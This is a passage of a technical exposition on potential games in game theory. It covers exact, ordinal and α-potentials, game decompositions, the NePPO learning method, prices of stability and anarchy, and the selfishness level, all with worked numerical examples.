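|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From top left, player 1 gains by moving to the bottom row, player 2 then gains by moving right, and player 1 gains by moving back to the top. Player 2 is indifferent between top right and top left. An ordinal potential would have to rise with each of the three gains and stay level when player 2 moves left, so it could not return to its starting value. A generalised ordinal potential can fall on that last move because player 2 gains nothing from it, so it can assign the cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the order of the moves.

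This freedom means that a generalised ordinal potential can miss equilibria. If every player is always indifferent, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium and every function is a generalised ordinal potential, including functions with a single peak, which identify only one of those equilibria.

Voorneveld's *Best-response potential games* (2000) requires only that each player's best replies to the others' pure strategies be the same in the original game as in a game with one shared payoff function. Such a function exists exactly when the original game has no best-response cycle, a result that *Ordinal Games* extends to preferences without numerical payoffs. Morris and Ui's definition of a best-response potential is stricter because it requires best replies to match under every belief about what the others will play, including uncertain ones. Every potential that meets their definition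 therefore meets Voorneveld's, but some that meet Voorneveld's do not meet theirs.

Every exact potential is also a weighted potential. Every weighted potential is a better-response potential, and every better-response potential is both an ordinal potential and a best-response potential in Morris and Ui's sense. Every ordinal potential is also a generalised ordinal potential and a Voorneveld potential.

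A game can have a best-response potential, even in Morris and Ui's sense, without having an ordinal potential. One example is Matching Pennies with a third option that pays 5 to whoever chooses it, regardless of what the other player does. This option is each player's best response to any belief, so the number of players who choose it is a best-response potential. But if both players use only heads and tails, they can still cycle through the four outcomes, with the player who switches gaining at every step, so the game has no ordinal or generalised ordinal potential.

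A game can also have many different ordinal potentials. In the concert game, one ordinal potential is 2 if both people choose Bach, 1 if both choose Stravinsky and 0 if they go separately, and another swaps the 2 and the 1. An ordinal potential can therefore have its maximum at either equilibrium, so the maximum gives no reason to favour one over the other.

### Cournot competition and mixed strategies

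Firms that choose their outputs, as in the earlier oligopoly example, are in what economists call Cournot competition. The exact potential in that example required straight-line demand but allowed the firms to have different costs. Monderer and Shapley also gave an ordinal potential that works for any demand curve, provided all firms have the same constant cost c per unit. If the price at total output Q is F(Q), firm i's profit is qᵢ(F(Q) − c), and the ordinal potential is

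P = q₁q₂…qₙ(F(Q) − c).

P is firm i's profit multiplied by the outputs of all the other firms. If those outputs are positive and stay fixed while firm i changes its own output, P and firm i's profit rise or fall together. The original game and the team game in which each firm receives P therefore have the same pure equilibria with positive outputs.

The multiplier can change a firm's best output when the other firms' outputs are uncertain. Suppose there are two firms, the price is 12 − Q, production is free, and firm 2 produces either 2 or 6 with equal probability. Firm 1's expected profit is q₁(8 − q₁), which is highest at an output of 4. If firm 1 received P instead, the case in which firm 2 produces 6 would count three times as much as the case in which it produces 2, and firm 1's best output would be 3.5. When firm 2's output is certain, both objectives give firm 1 the same best output,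 which is 5 if firm 2 produces 2 and 3 if firm 2 produces 6.

Mixed equilibria can change for the same reason. A team game that pays 1 if the two players attend the same concert and 0 otherwise has the same pure equilibria as the concert game. In the team game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Bach with probability 1/2, whereas in the concert game player 1 chooses Bach with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3.

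Choosing a different function does not always help. Aner Sela found an ordinal potential game whose mixed extension, in which players choose probabilities as their strategies, has no ordinal potential. Morris and Ui's game with x = 3 and y = 1 is another case. In pure strategies it has an ordinal potential, which is 3 if the players choose the same strategy, 2 if they choose strategies 2 and 3, 1 if they choose 1 and 2, and 0 if they choose 1 and 3. But the players can go round in a circle using mixed strategies:

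| Move | Mixed strategy before | Mixed strategy after | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0%, 60%, 40% | 30%, 0%, 70% | 0.030 |
| Player 2 | 82%, 18%, 0% | 82%, 0%, 18% | 0.018 |
| Player 1 | 30%, 0%, 70% | 0%, 60%, 40% | 0.024 |
| Player 2 | 82%, 0%, 18% | 82%, 18%, 0% | 0.036 |

The percentages are the probabilities of strategies 1, 2 and 3. Each move benefits the player who makes it, and after four moves both players are back at their starting strategies, so the mixed extension cannot have an ordinal potential of any kind. The game does have a best-response potential, so its mixed equilibria still match those of a team game.

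### Noisy responses and a comparison

Models of imperfect decision-makers depend on more than the order of payoffs. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) studies logit dynamics, in which a randomly selected player revises their strategy at each step and chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows it approaches a best response. A payoff term that depends only on the opponents' strategies multiplies all the exponentials by the same number and cancels out, so a game with an exact potential P has the same choice probabilities as its team game. In the long run, each combination of strategies s occurs with probability proportional to exp(βP(s)). These probabilities form what physicists call a Gibbs distribution.

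If the potential is weighted, player i behaves like a member of the team whose β is multiplied by wᵢ. Players with different weights therefore respond with different levels of noise in the team game, and Morris and Ui note that studies of noisy responses rely on the weights being equal. If the game has only a better-response potential, choice probabilities in the team game can be far from those in the original. At β = 1, a player in the running Prisoner's Dilemma is about 20 times as likely to defect as to cooperate against a cooperator, because defecting gains 3. In a team game whose shared payoff is the number of defectors, defecting gains 1, so the player is about 2.7 times as likely to defect.

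The table compares what carries over from the team game to the original. An improvement path is a series of pure-strategy switches, each of which benefits the player who makes it.

| Match with a common-payoff game | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibria | Improvement paths | Logit responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact potential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted potential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with adjusted noise |
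| Better-response potential | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best-response potential (Morris and Ui) | Yes | Yes | Best-response moves only | No |
| Ordinal potential | Yes | Not in general | Yes | No |
| Generalised ordinal potential | Some may be missing | Not in general | Yes, but the team game may have extra ones | No |
| Best-response potential (Voorneveld) | Yes | Not in general | Best-response moves only | No |

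An analyst who only needs a game's equilibria can use a best-response potential, as defined by Morris and Ui. Morris and Ui observe that this is also enough for studying fictitious play, a learning process in which each player responds optimally to how often the others have chosen each strategy so far.

### A function that matches one equilibrium and nothing else

Showing that an equilibrium maximises some common function is almost useless by itself. For any game with a pure equilibrium s*, we can define a function that is 1 at s* and 0 everywhere else. Its only maximiser is s*, but constructing it uses nothing about the payoffs except that s* is an equilibrium, which the analyst had to know beforehand.

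In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, this function is 1 at mutual defection and 0 in the other three cells. If both players received it as their payoff, mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium, because a player who defected alone would still get 0, whereas in the original game that player gains 3. The function would be the same for any other two-by-two game with an equilibrium in that cell.

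For some games, no team game with the same strategies has even the same equilibria. Matching Pennies is an example, because it has no pure equilibrium and every finite common-payoff game has at least one.

### What exact equivalence leaves out

Exact potentials preserve every property in the table, but the table covers only what players do when each chooses alone. They do not preserve Pareto rankings. In the running game, the potential is highest at mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

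Total welfare can change just as drastically. Biggar and Shames prove that for any game and any combination of strategies, some strategically equivalent game has its highest total payoff at that combination. They choose two players and give each a large bonus whenever all of that player's opponents play their part of the combination. In the running example, the total becomes highest where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects if player 1 gets a bonus of 100 whenever player 2 defects, and player 2 gets a bonus of 100 whenever player 1 cooperates.

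| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6, 106 | 100, 109 |
| Player 1 defects | 9, 0 | 101, 1 |

The total is now 209 in the chosen cell and at most 112 elsewhere. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so both still gain by defecting, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Biggar and Shames add that the same construction can make any combination Pareto optimal.

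The team game can also lose gains from joint deviations. Suppose two colleagues each choose between old and new software. They get 5 each if both use the new software and 3 each if both use the old. If they choose differently, the one with the old software gets 4 and the other gets 0. The exact potential is 3 if both use the old software, 1 if both use the new and 0 if they differ. Starting from the old software, the colleagues would each gain 2 by switching together, but the potential would fall by 2. If they can make a binding agreement, they therefore have a good reason to switch in the original game but not in the team game. Repeating a game can also break the equivalence, because a player's choice in one round may influence the opponents' choices in later rounds and so change the opponent-only terms.

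## Games that match a common function only in part

Players can still have a good deal of common interest in a game without a potential. An analyst can separate out the part of the game that a common function describes and study the remainder, or approximate the whole game with a common function and track the errors.

### Potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) proved in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that every finite game splits in exactly one way into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts, whose payoffs add up to those of the original game.

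The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff is the average of that payoff over the player's own strategies, computed for each choice by the others. These averages are opponent-only terms. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the average is 7.5 if the other player cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects.

| | Nonstrategic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7.5, 7.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only player 1 defects | 7.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
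| Only player 2 defects | 0.5, 7.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Candogan and colleagues divide the remainder by finding the function φ whose changes best fit, by least squares, the gains a player makes by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. The changes in φ make up the potential part, and the differences that remain make up the harmonic part. The running game has an exact potential, so its harmonic part is zero. In Matching Pennies the best φ is constant, so the whole game is harmonic.

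In the nonstrategic part of a game, no player can affect their own payoff, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. The potential part always has a pure equilibrium. The harmonic part almost never does, because the gains from all possible single-player switches away from any combination of strategies add up to zero. At a pure equilibrium none of these gains is positive, so they must all be zero, which means every player is indifferent between all their strategies given what the others play. The harmonic part always has an equilibrium in which each player picks every strategy with equal probability, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. With two players who have equally many strategies, this is the only equilibrium, except in special cases.

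The harmonic part accounts for a larger share of the degrees of freedom as games get larger. A game with two players and two strategies each has eight payoffs, and requiring an exact potential removes only one degree of freedom, which corresponds to the single loop in the test for a potential. A game with two players and ten strategies each has 200 payoffs, and the games of that size with exact potentials have 119 degrees of freedom. With three such players, the numbers are 3,000 and 1,299.

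These parts come from arithmetic and need not match any player's motives. In an example from Candogan and colleagues, three drivers each choose one of two roads. Driver A loses 2 for each other driver on the same road. Driver B loses 1 by sharing a road with driver C, who gains 1 from it, and A's choice doesn't affect the payoff of either. Yet in the potential part, B and C each lose 1 by sharing a road with A, and in the harmonic part they each gain 1 from it. A potential can represent only mutual interactions, so the split turns A's one-sided interest of 2 into a shared interest of 1 and an opposed interest of 1.

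### Common-interest and zero-sum parts

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2020), in *Strategic decompositions of normal form games*, divide games differently, and their method also covers strategies chosen from an interval. For two players, it first subtracts row and column averages from each player's payoff table, as in the test for a potential. The resulting tables contain only the interaction between the two choices. Half the sum of these tables is the common-interest part, and half their difference is the zero-sum part. The subtracted payoffs form a third part, in which a player's gain from switching does not depend on the other's choice, so each player has a dominant strategy there unless there are ties.

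In the running game the two interaction tables are identical, so the zero-sum part vanishes. The common-interest part pays each player 0.5 if their choices differ and −0.5 if they match. In the third part, defecting always pays 2 more than cooperating. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains 2 + 1 = 3, and defecting against a defector gains 2 − 1 = 1. (Hwang and Rey-Bellet list the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example of a game that consists of the third part alone. That is true only when defecting gains the same amount in both cases.)

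The common-interest and zero-sum parts both have an equilibrium in which each player chooses all of their strategies with equal probability. This is normally the only equilibrium of the zero-sum part, while the common-interest part typically has pure equilibria as well.

The equilibria of the whole game depend on the sizes of the parts. Hwang and Rey-Bellet build a symmetric game with three strategies from a coordination game that pays 2 for matching and −1 otherwise, a game of Rock-Paper-Scissors with stakes of 1, and a bonus of 1 for choosing the first strategy. Of its seven symmetric equilibria, three are pure, three mix two strategies, and one mixes all three with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. This last one is not an equilibrium of any of the parts. If the bonus rises above 4, the first strategy becomes dominant. If the stakes in Rock-Paper-Scissors rise above 4 instead, the game has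 no pure equilibrium.

### Half the sum, half the difference and the coco value

A two-player game can also be split into a team part and a zero-sum part without averaging. In the team part, each player receives half the sum of the two original payoffs, (u₁ + u₂)/2. In the zero-sum part, player 1 receives half the difference, (u₁ − u₂)/2, and player 2 receives the negative of that. *Cooperation and Competition in Strategic Games with Private Information* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) uses this split as the basis for a solution known as the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive.

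| | Team part, each player | Zero-sum part, player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| Only player 1 defects | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Only player 2 defects | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

The coco value gives player 1 the highest payoff in the team part plus the value of the zero-sum part, and gives player 2 the same team payoff minus that value. The value of the zero-sum part is the most that player 1 can guarantee there. In the running game, the highest payoff in the team part is 6. Both players do best to defect in the zero-sum part, which gives it a value of 0, so the coco value is (6, 6).

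Self-interested players still need a binding agreement to reach (6, 6), and Kalai and Kalai assume that they can make one. In the team part, cooperating is better by 1.5 against a cooperator and by 3.5 against a defector, but in the zero-sum part defecting is always better by 4.5, so defecting is better overall.

They also assume side payments. The running game doesn't need any, because mutual cooperation already gives each player 6. In the concert game, the highest total is 5, when both players choose Bach. Player 1 then gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. The zero-sum part has a value of 0, so the coco value is (2.5, 2.5), and player 1 has to pay 1.5 to player 2. This only makes sense if the players can measure their enjoyment in money, and *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) states this assumption explicitly.

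Treating payoffs as money also determines how they compare across players. Multiplying player 1's payoffs in the running game by 1,000 changes the coco value to (4,999.5, 4,000.5). Player 2 works, while player 1 slacks off, collects 9,000 and pays 4,000.5 to player 2.

The zero-sum part reflects what the players could threaten to do if they failed to agree. Kalai and Kalai (2013) point out in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions that account for such threats coincide in two-player games with side payments and no private information. These include solutions by Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten. The coco value extends them to games with private information. Extending it to more players is harder, because the value of a two-player zero-sum game has no simple equivalent for three or more players. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021)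 defines a more general value that coincides with the coco value in two-player games with private information.

The team part can describe incentives poorly. It is half of total welfare, so using it alone amounts to replacing the players' payoffs. In the running game, it misstates the gain from defecting by 4.5, even though the game has an exact potential. Candogan and colleagues make the same criticism with a game in which each player's payoff depends only on their own choice.

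### Potential functions with an error

A function Φ is an α-potential if, for every player i, every switch from sᵢ to tᵢ and every choice s₋ᵢ by the others,

|[uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] − [Φ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Φ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)]| ≤ α.

When one player switches strategies, the change in Φ differs from that player's gain by at most α. An exact potential has α = 0. A game with an α-potential for a small α is also called a near-potential game.

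Suppose s maximises Φ, and player i switches from sᵢ to some tᵢ. Since Φ cannot rise,

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ [Φ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Φ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] + α ≤ α.

No player can gain more than α by switching, so s is an α-approximate equilibrium of the original game. The proof requires only that no player can raise Φ by switching alone, so it covers every equilibrium of the team game in which everyone receives Φ, including those that don't maximise Φ.

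An example shows the effect of the error. Two players play a common-payoff game that pays 1 at top left, 0.9 at top right and bottom left, and 0 at bottom right. With the same moves, they also play Matching Pennies for stakes of 0.1, and player 1 wins at top left and bottom right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0 |
| Bottom | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, −0.1 |

Any switch by one player changes the Matching Pennies payoff by 0.2, so the common function is an α-potential with α = 0.2. It peaks at top left, which is not an exact equilibrium because player 2 gains 0.1 by moving right, though this gain is within the bound of 0.2. If the common function were 1 at top right instead of 0.9, player 2 would gain the full 0.2, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

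An approximate equilibrium may not last if players act on small gains. Top is dominant for player 1, so the only exact equilibrium is top right, where the common function equals 0.9.

No other function gives an α below 0.2 in this game. The gains around the loop of four switches add up to 0.8, but the changes in any function around the loop add up to zero. The four errors must therefore add up to 0.8, so at least one of them must be 0.2 or more. Spreading the error evenly over the switches makes each error exactly 0.2. By the same argument, the smallest possible α in any game with two players and two strategies each is a quarter of the absolute value of the loop's total.

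Candogan and colleagues derive a similar guarantee from the distance between a game and its closest potential game. Their distance sums squared payoff differences over all cells, which makes an exact formula possible but loosens the bound. For the game above, the bound guarantees only a 0.57-approximate equilibrium. They note that a distance based on the largest single error would give better bounds.

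### Computing approximate potentials

For players who choose numbers from an interval, an exact potential requires the cross-derivatives of each pair of players to be equal. Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, apply a formula that turns the failure of this test into a value of α. If L is the length of the longest interval, they construct a function with

α = (L²/2) × max Σⱼ |∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ − ∂²uⱼ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ|,

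where the maximum is over all players i and all combinations of actions.

Their main application is to networks in which player i's payoff is

uᵢ = −½aᵢ² + βᵢaᵢ + γaᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼaⱼ.

Here βᵢ is the player's own inclination to act, Gᵢⱼ is the influence of player j's action on player i, and γ is the overall strength of these influences. If Gᵢⱼ = Gⱼᵢ for every pair of players, the game has an exact potential. Otherwise, Rokade and colleagues replace each pair's two influences with their average and use the potential of the resulting game. With actions between −1 and 1 and γ = 1, this gives an α equal to the largest value of Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ − Gⱼᵢ| over all players i.

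The accuracy of this approximation depends on the size of α relative to the payoffs. In one example, four friends influence each other almost equally, α is 0.33, and the largest possible payoff is 3.30. In a similar network with a highly influential member, α is 0.35 but payoffs can reach 12.48, so the relative error is much smaller.

An α-potential also helps players find an approximate equilibrium. Suppose they take turns and switch to a best response only if it gains them more than α + ε, for a small positive ε. Each switch then raises Φ by more than ε, which can happen only finitely many times if Φ is bounded. When the switching stops, no player can gain more than α + ε by switching. Rokade and colleagues simulated 100 networks of 100 players, with both positive and negative influences. Play settled within 10,000 steps in all 100 networks with this threshold, compared with 89 networks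 under ordinary best responses.

A formula for an α-potential may not give the one with the smallest α. In games with finitely many strategies, linear programming can find that function. Chen and Maheshwari (2026), in *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems*, study games with continuous actions in which each player knows only their own payoff function. Checking a candidate function against every possible change of action is infeasible, so their method searches for small sets of changes that are hardest to fit. For each set, the players adjust the function's parameters by exchanging estimates with their neighbours, without revealing their payoff functions.

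The loop in the two-player test game adds up to 8, so the smallest possible α is 2, and the method's best run reached 2.07. In a three-player network game, the method reduced α by about 18%, from the formula's 0.448 to 0.369. With 50 players, the best of nine settings reduced α from 33.5 to 31.8, and five brought no improvement. An α of 31.8 is a weak guarantee in that game, because each player gets only about 50 when everyone chooses the highest action.

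### NePPO: learning a function that fits near one equilibrium

To show that a particular combination of strategies is an equilibrium, we need a common function to be accurate only for switches away from that combination. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train AI agents that have separate rewards. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and Jᵢ is agent i's expected long-run reward.

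For a candidate function Φ, let π be an equilibrium of the team game in which every agent receives Φ. Let πᵢ′ be the policy that maximises agent i's own reward when the others follow π. The method scores Φ by

Fᵢ(Φ) = [Φ(π) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)] + [Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π)].

The first bracket is the drop in Φ when agent i switches to πᵢ′, and the second is agent i's gain from the switch. The first cannot be negative because π is an equilibrium of the team game, and the second because πᵢ′ is a best response. If Fᵢ is at most α for every agent, no agent can gain more than α by switching alone, so π is an α-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

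The training procedure adjusts Φ to make the largest Fᵢ as small as possible. At each step, it trains a team on each of two slightly different versions of Φ, using an existing algorithm for cooperative games. It then trains a best response for each agent, compares the scores and moves Φ towards the better version.

Kalanther and colleagues prove that the score can be zero in a game without an exact potential. Their example is this game:

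| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

The payoff changes around the loop add up to 1.25, so every α-potential has an α of at least about 0.31. The team game can still lead to an exact equilibrium of the original game. If Φ is a weighted average of the two payoffs, with weight w on player 1's, then the team chooses top left whenever w is above 0.6. Top left is an exact equilibrium, and both scores are zero there. In a training run, w settled at about 0.75. With equal weights, the team would choose bottom left, where player 1 can gain 0.5 by switching.

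A zero score is easy to achieve if we already know a pure equilibrium at which any player who switches alone gets a lower payoff. The function that is 1 at that equilibrium and 0 elsewhere achieves it, provided the team finds the maximum. NePPO is useful because it searches for a suitable function when the equilibrium is unknown.

In another experiment, Kalanther and colleagues varied the amount of conflict in the game above, from 0 for the version shown to 1 for Matching Pennies. They compared NePPO with IPPO, which trains each agent on its own reward, and MAPPO, which trains all agents on the total reward. The table gives the regret, the most either player could still gain by switching strategies after training.

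| Conflict | IPPO | MAPPO | NePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | did not converge | 1.1 | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | did not converge | 1.4 | 0.052 |
| 0.8 | did not converge | 1.7 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.011 | not applicable | 0 |

NePPO succeeded on Matching Pennies, even though no team game with the same strategies has the same equilibria, because of the form of Φ in this experiment. Φ was −(x − p)² − (y − q)², where x and y are the players' probabilities of choosing their second strategies. Unlike an expected payoff, this function can have its only peak at a mixed strategy. But its parameters p and q are the proposed equilibrium strategies, so learning Φ here amounts to searching for an equilibrium directly.

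A harder test used Simple World Comm, a six-agent simulation in which some agents collect food while the others try to tag them. The experimenters built Φ from a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with weights that depended on the situation. NePPO's regret was 11.14, compared with 23.90 for IPPO and 51.78 for MAPPO. That is a clear improvement but still far from an exact equilibrium, and the real regret may be higher, since the experimenters had to estimate it by training best responses. They also have no proof that the training procedure converges.

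### Why a small α does not guarantee high welfare

Even an exact potential is no guide to welfare, because it omits the opponent-only terms. These terms have no effect on α either.

In the game with Matching Pennies for stakes of 0.1, suppose player 1 also loses 100 whenever player 2 chooses right. The common function is still an α-potential with α = 0.2, and top right is still the only equilibrium. But when player 2 moves from left to right, player 2's payoff rises by only 0.1, while player 1's now falls by 100.3.

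Payoff terms that depend only on opponents' actions can also make equilibria efficient. Candogan and colleagues show how to change the nonstrategic part of a game with pure equilibria so that these equilibria become exactly the Pareto-optimal combinations of actions. Therefore, α alone cannot bound welfare.

Rokade and colleagues do prove a welfare bound for their network games, but it depends on how strongly the players influence each other. If |γ| is below ½, no influence Gᵢⱼ exceeds 1/n in size for n players, and the players' own inclinations βᵢ are small enough, then the highest possible total payoff is at most

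(1 + 2|γ|)³ / (1 − 2|γ|)²

times the total at the peak of their α-potential. At γ = 0.1 this ratio is 2.7, and at γ = 0.4 it is about 146. The bound doesn't shrink to 1 when influence is mutual and α is zero, because each player still ignores the effect of their action on the others.

The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound allows. With two players, γ = 0.4, influences of ½ in both directions and βᵢ = 0.2, each player chooses an action of 0.25 in equilibrium. Actions of 0.33 would maximise total welfare, which is about 6% lower in equilibrium. A sharper version of the bound, which uses the eigenvalues of the influence matrix, still allows a ratio of 5.6.

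An outcome with lower regret can even have lower welfare. In the two-by-two game where NePPO finds an exact equilibrium, the players' payoffs total 2 at that equilibrium, while MAPPO reaches an outcome that totals 2.25 but is not an equilibrium. The score measures only how far the agents are from equilibrium, so a higher total does not improve it. Kalanther and colleagues suggest that designers could build Φ from a system-wide goal plus a small learned correction, which would favour some equilibria over others.

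## When maximising welfare is an equilibrium for self-interested players

Suppose a choice of strategies s gives the highest possible total payoff W, and one player considers switching to another strategy. Let D be the amount by which the switch would lower W, and let L be the total loss to the other players. W changes by the deviator's gain minus the others' loss, so

deviator's gain = L − D.

The welfare maximiser s is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game if and only if L ≤ D for every player and every switch. D is never negative, because s maximises W. If no single switch away from s would hurt anyone else, L is never positive, so the condition holds.

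In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a player who abandons mutual cooperation lowers the other player's payoff by 6 and the total by 3, so the player who deviates gains 3 and the condition fails. In the concert example, two people get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach. If player 1 left the Bach concert, the other person's payoff would fall by 1 and the total by 5. The condition holds for both players, so going to Bach together is an equilibrium and also maximises the total payoff. The formula applies only when welfare is the sum of payoffs. For other welfare functions, such as the product or the minimum, the analyst has to check each player's best response directly.

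If the condition fails, a planner may look for the equilibrium with the highest total instead, but that can be a much harder problem. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, study networks in which each person picks one of two actions and benefits from matching their neighbours. Efficient algorithms can find the welfare maximiser and the potential maximiser in these games. But finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The welfare maximiser may not be an equilibrium, because someone with one neighbour in each of two groups may slightly prefer to match the first neighbour even though the second would benefit far more from a match.

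### Rescaling one player's payoffs

Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant can change which outcome has the highest total without affecting the equilibrium. In the running game, if player 1's payoffs are multiplied by k, the total is 9k when player 1 defects alone and 6k + 6 when both players cooperate. The highest total therefore moves from mutual cooperation to player 1 defecting alone once k exceeds 2. With k = 10, for example, the totals are 90 and 66. Neither outcome is an equilibrium. When player 1 defects alone, player 2 can gain 1 by defecting as well.

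### The prices of stability and anarchy

Two ratios measure how far equilibria fall short of the best total. The price of stability is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total at the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is the same ratio for the worst equilibrium. When players minimise costs, each ratio is instead the equilibrium's total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost. A price of stability of 1 means that some welfare maximiser is an equilibrium. The price of stability is the more relevant ratio when someone can suggest an equilibrium to the players but can't force them to leave it.

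The running game has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 12/2 = 6. In the earlier example with two drivers and two roads, both are 40/35, or about 1.14.

These ratios are meaningful only if the payoff scale has a non-arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to both players' payoffs in every cell of the running game would give them no reason to act differently, but it would lower the ratio from 6 to 32/22, or about 1.45. Apt and Schäfer point out that multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number leaves the prices unchanged, but adding a constant does not.

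### A bound from the potential

A potential can limit the price of stability even though it does not measure welfare. The standard example is fair cost sharing, in which players choose facilities, such as the links of a network, and everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its fixed cost. If xₖ players use facility k, which costs cₖ, Rosenthal's potential is

P = Σₖ cₖ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/xₖ).

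The total cost C is the sum of cₖ over the facilities in use. For each of these facilities, the bracket is between 1 and the harmonic number Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of players, so C ≤ P ≤ Hₙ × C for any choice of strategies.

Now let s minimise P, and let s* minimise C. Then

C(s) ≤ P(s) ≤ P(s*) ≤ Hₙ × C(s*).

The first and last steps use the inequalities above, and the middle step holds because s minimises P. Since s is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most Hₙ. Hₙ grows slowly, from 1.83 for three players to about 5.19 for a hundred.

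An example with three players can come as close to this bound as we like. Suppose each player needs a connection and can either share a link that costs 1.01 in total or use a private link, which costs 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2 and 1/3 for player 3. The cheapest solution overall is for all three to share.

Player 3 would then pay about 0.337, slightly more than the private link costs. Sharing can never cost player 3 less than this, so player 3 always leaves. The other two would then pay 0.505 each, so player 2 leaves too, and player 1 prefers a private link at 1 to paying 1.01 alone. In the only equilibrium, all three players use private links, at a total cost of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83.

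The price of anarchy can be much higher. Suppose n players can all use either a facility that costs n or one that costs 1. If everyone shares the expensive one, each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone to the cheaper one, so the worst equilibrium costs n times as much as the best outcome.

The three-player example relies on one-way links. If links worked in both directions and joining the shared link were free, players 1 and 2 could go through the junction to player 3's cheap link, and all three could connect for a total of 1/3. *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) proves a bound that grows more slowly than Hₙ for two-way networks in which everyone needs to reach the same destination. *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014) improves the general bound for two-way networks by studying the minima of the potential more closely.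 That method is limited because the minimum of the potential is sometimes not the best equilibrium.

The same argument works for traffic. If the cost of each road rises in a straight line with the number of cars on it, Rosenthal's potential lies between half the total cost and the total cost, so the price of stability is at most 2. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) gives the exact worst case as 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.58.

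### The selfishness level

The prices measure how much welfare the players lose, but not how strongly they are tempted to leave the best outcome. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level measures that temptation. It is the smallest λ at which some welfare maximiser is an equilibrium once λ times total welfare is added to each player's payoff.

Player i stays at a welfare maximiser s rather than switching to tᵢ if the gain from switching is at most λ times the fall in total welfare. So λ must be at least as large as what Apt and Schäfer call the appeal factor of the switch:

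[uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] / [W(s) − W(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)].

In the notation above, this is L/D − 1. For the running game it is 6/3 − 1 = 1, the level found earlier.

The formula doesn't work if a player can gain by switching to another outcome with the same total welfare. Because welfare doesn't fall, adding a multiple of it to the player's payoff can't prevent the switch. Apt and Schäfer call a welfare maximiser *stable* if no player can gain in this way. They prove that the selfishness level is finite if and only if some stable maximiser has bounded appeal factors. To calculate the level, we find the largest appeal factor of a profitable switch at each stable maximiser and take the smallest of these. The level is zero if some stable maximiser has no profitable switches.

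A finite game therefore has a finite selfishness level exactly when it has a stable welfare maximiser. Every finite game with an ordinal potential has one, because the welfare maximiser with the highest potential is stable. If a player could gain by moving alone from it to another welfare maximiser, that other maximiser would have a higher potential, which is a contradiction.

A game can have a pure equilibrium and still have an infinite selfishness level. Suppose the players in Matching Pennies can also stand their coins on edge, and both lose 1 if either of them does so. The only pure equilibrium is both coins on edge, with a total payoff of −2. The four outcomes with no coin on edge have the highest total, 0, but in each of them one player would gain by turning their coin over, so the selfishness level is infinite. It drops to zero if the players may use mixed strategies, because tossing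 the coins is an equilibrium that maximises welfare.

Apt and Schäfer calculate the level for several well-known games:

- In a Prisoner's Dilemma with n players, cooperating costs the cooperator c and gives b to each of the others. The level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With c = 1 and b = 2, it falls from 1 for two players to 1/3 for three, because each act of cooperation helps more people.
- In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common fund, which is multiplied by c and divided equally among all n players. The level is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1), or zero if c is at least n. With c = 2, it rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.8 for ten. The total return on a contribution is fixed here, so a larger group only reduces the contributor's own share of it.
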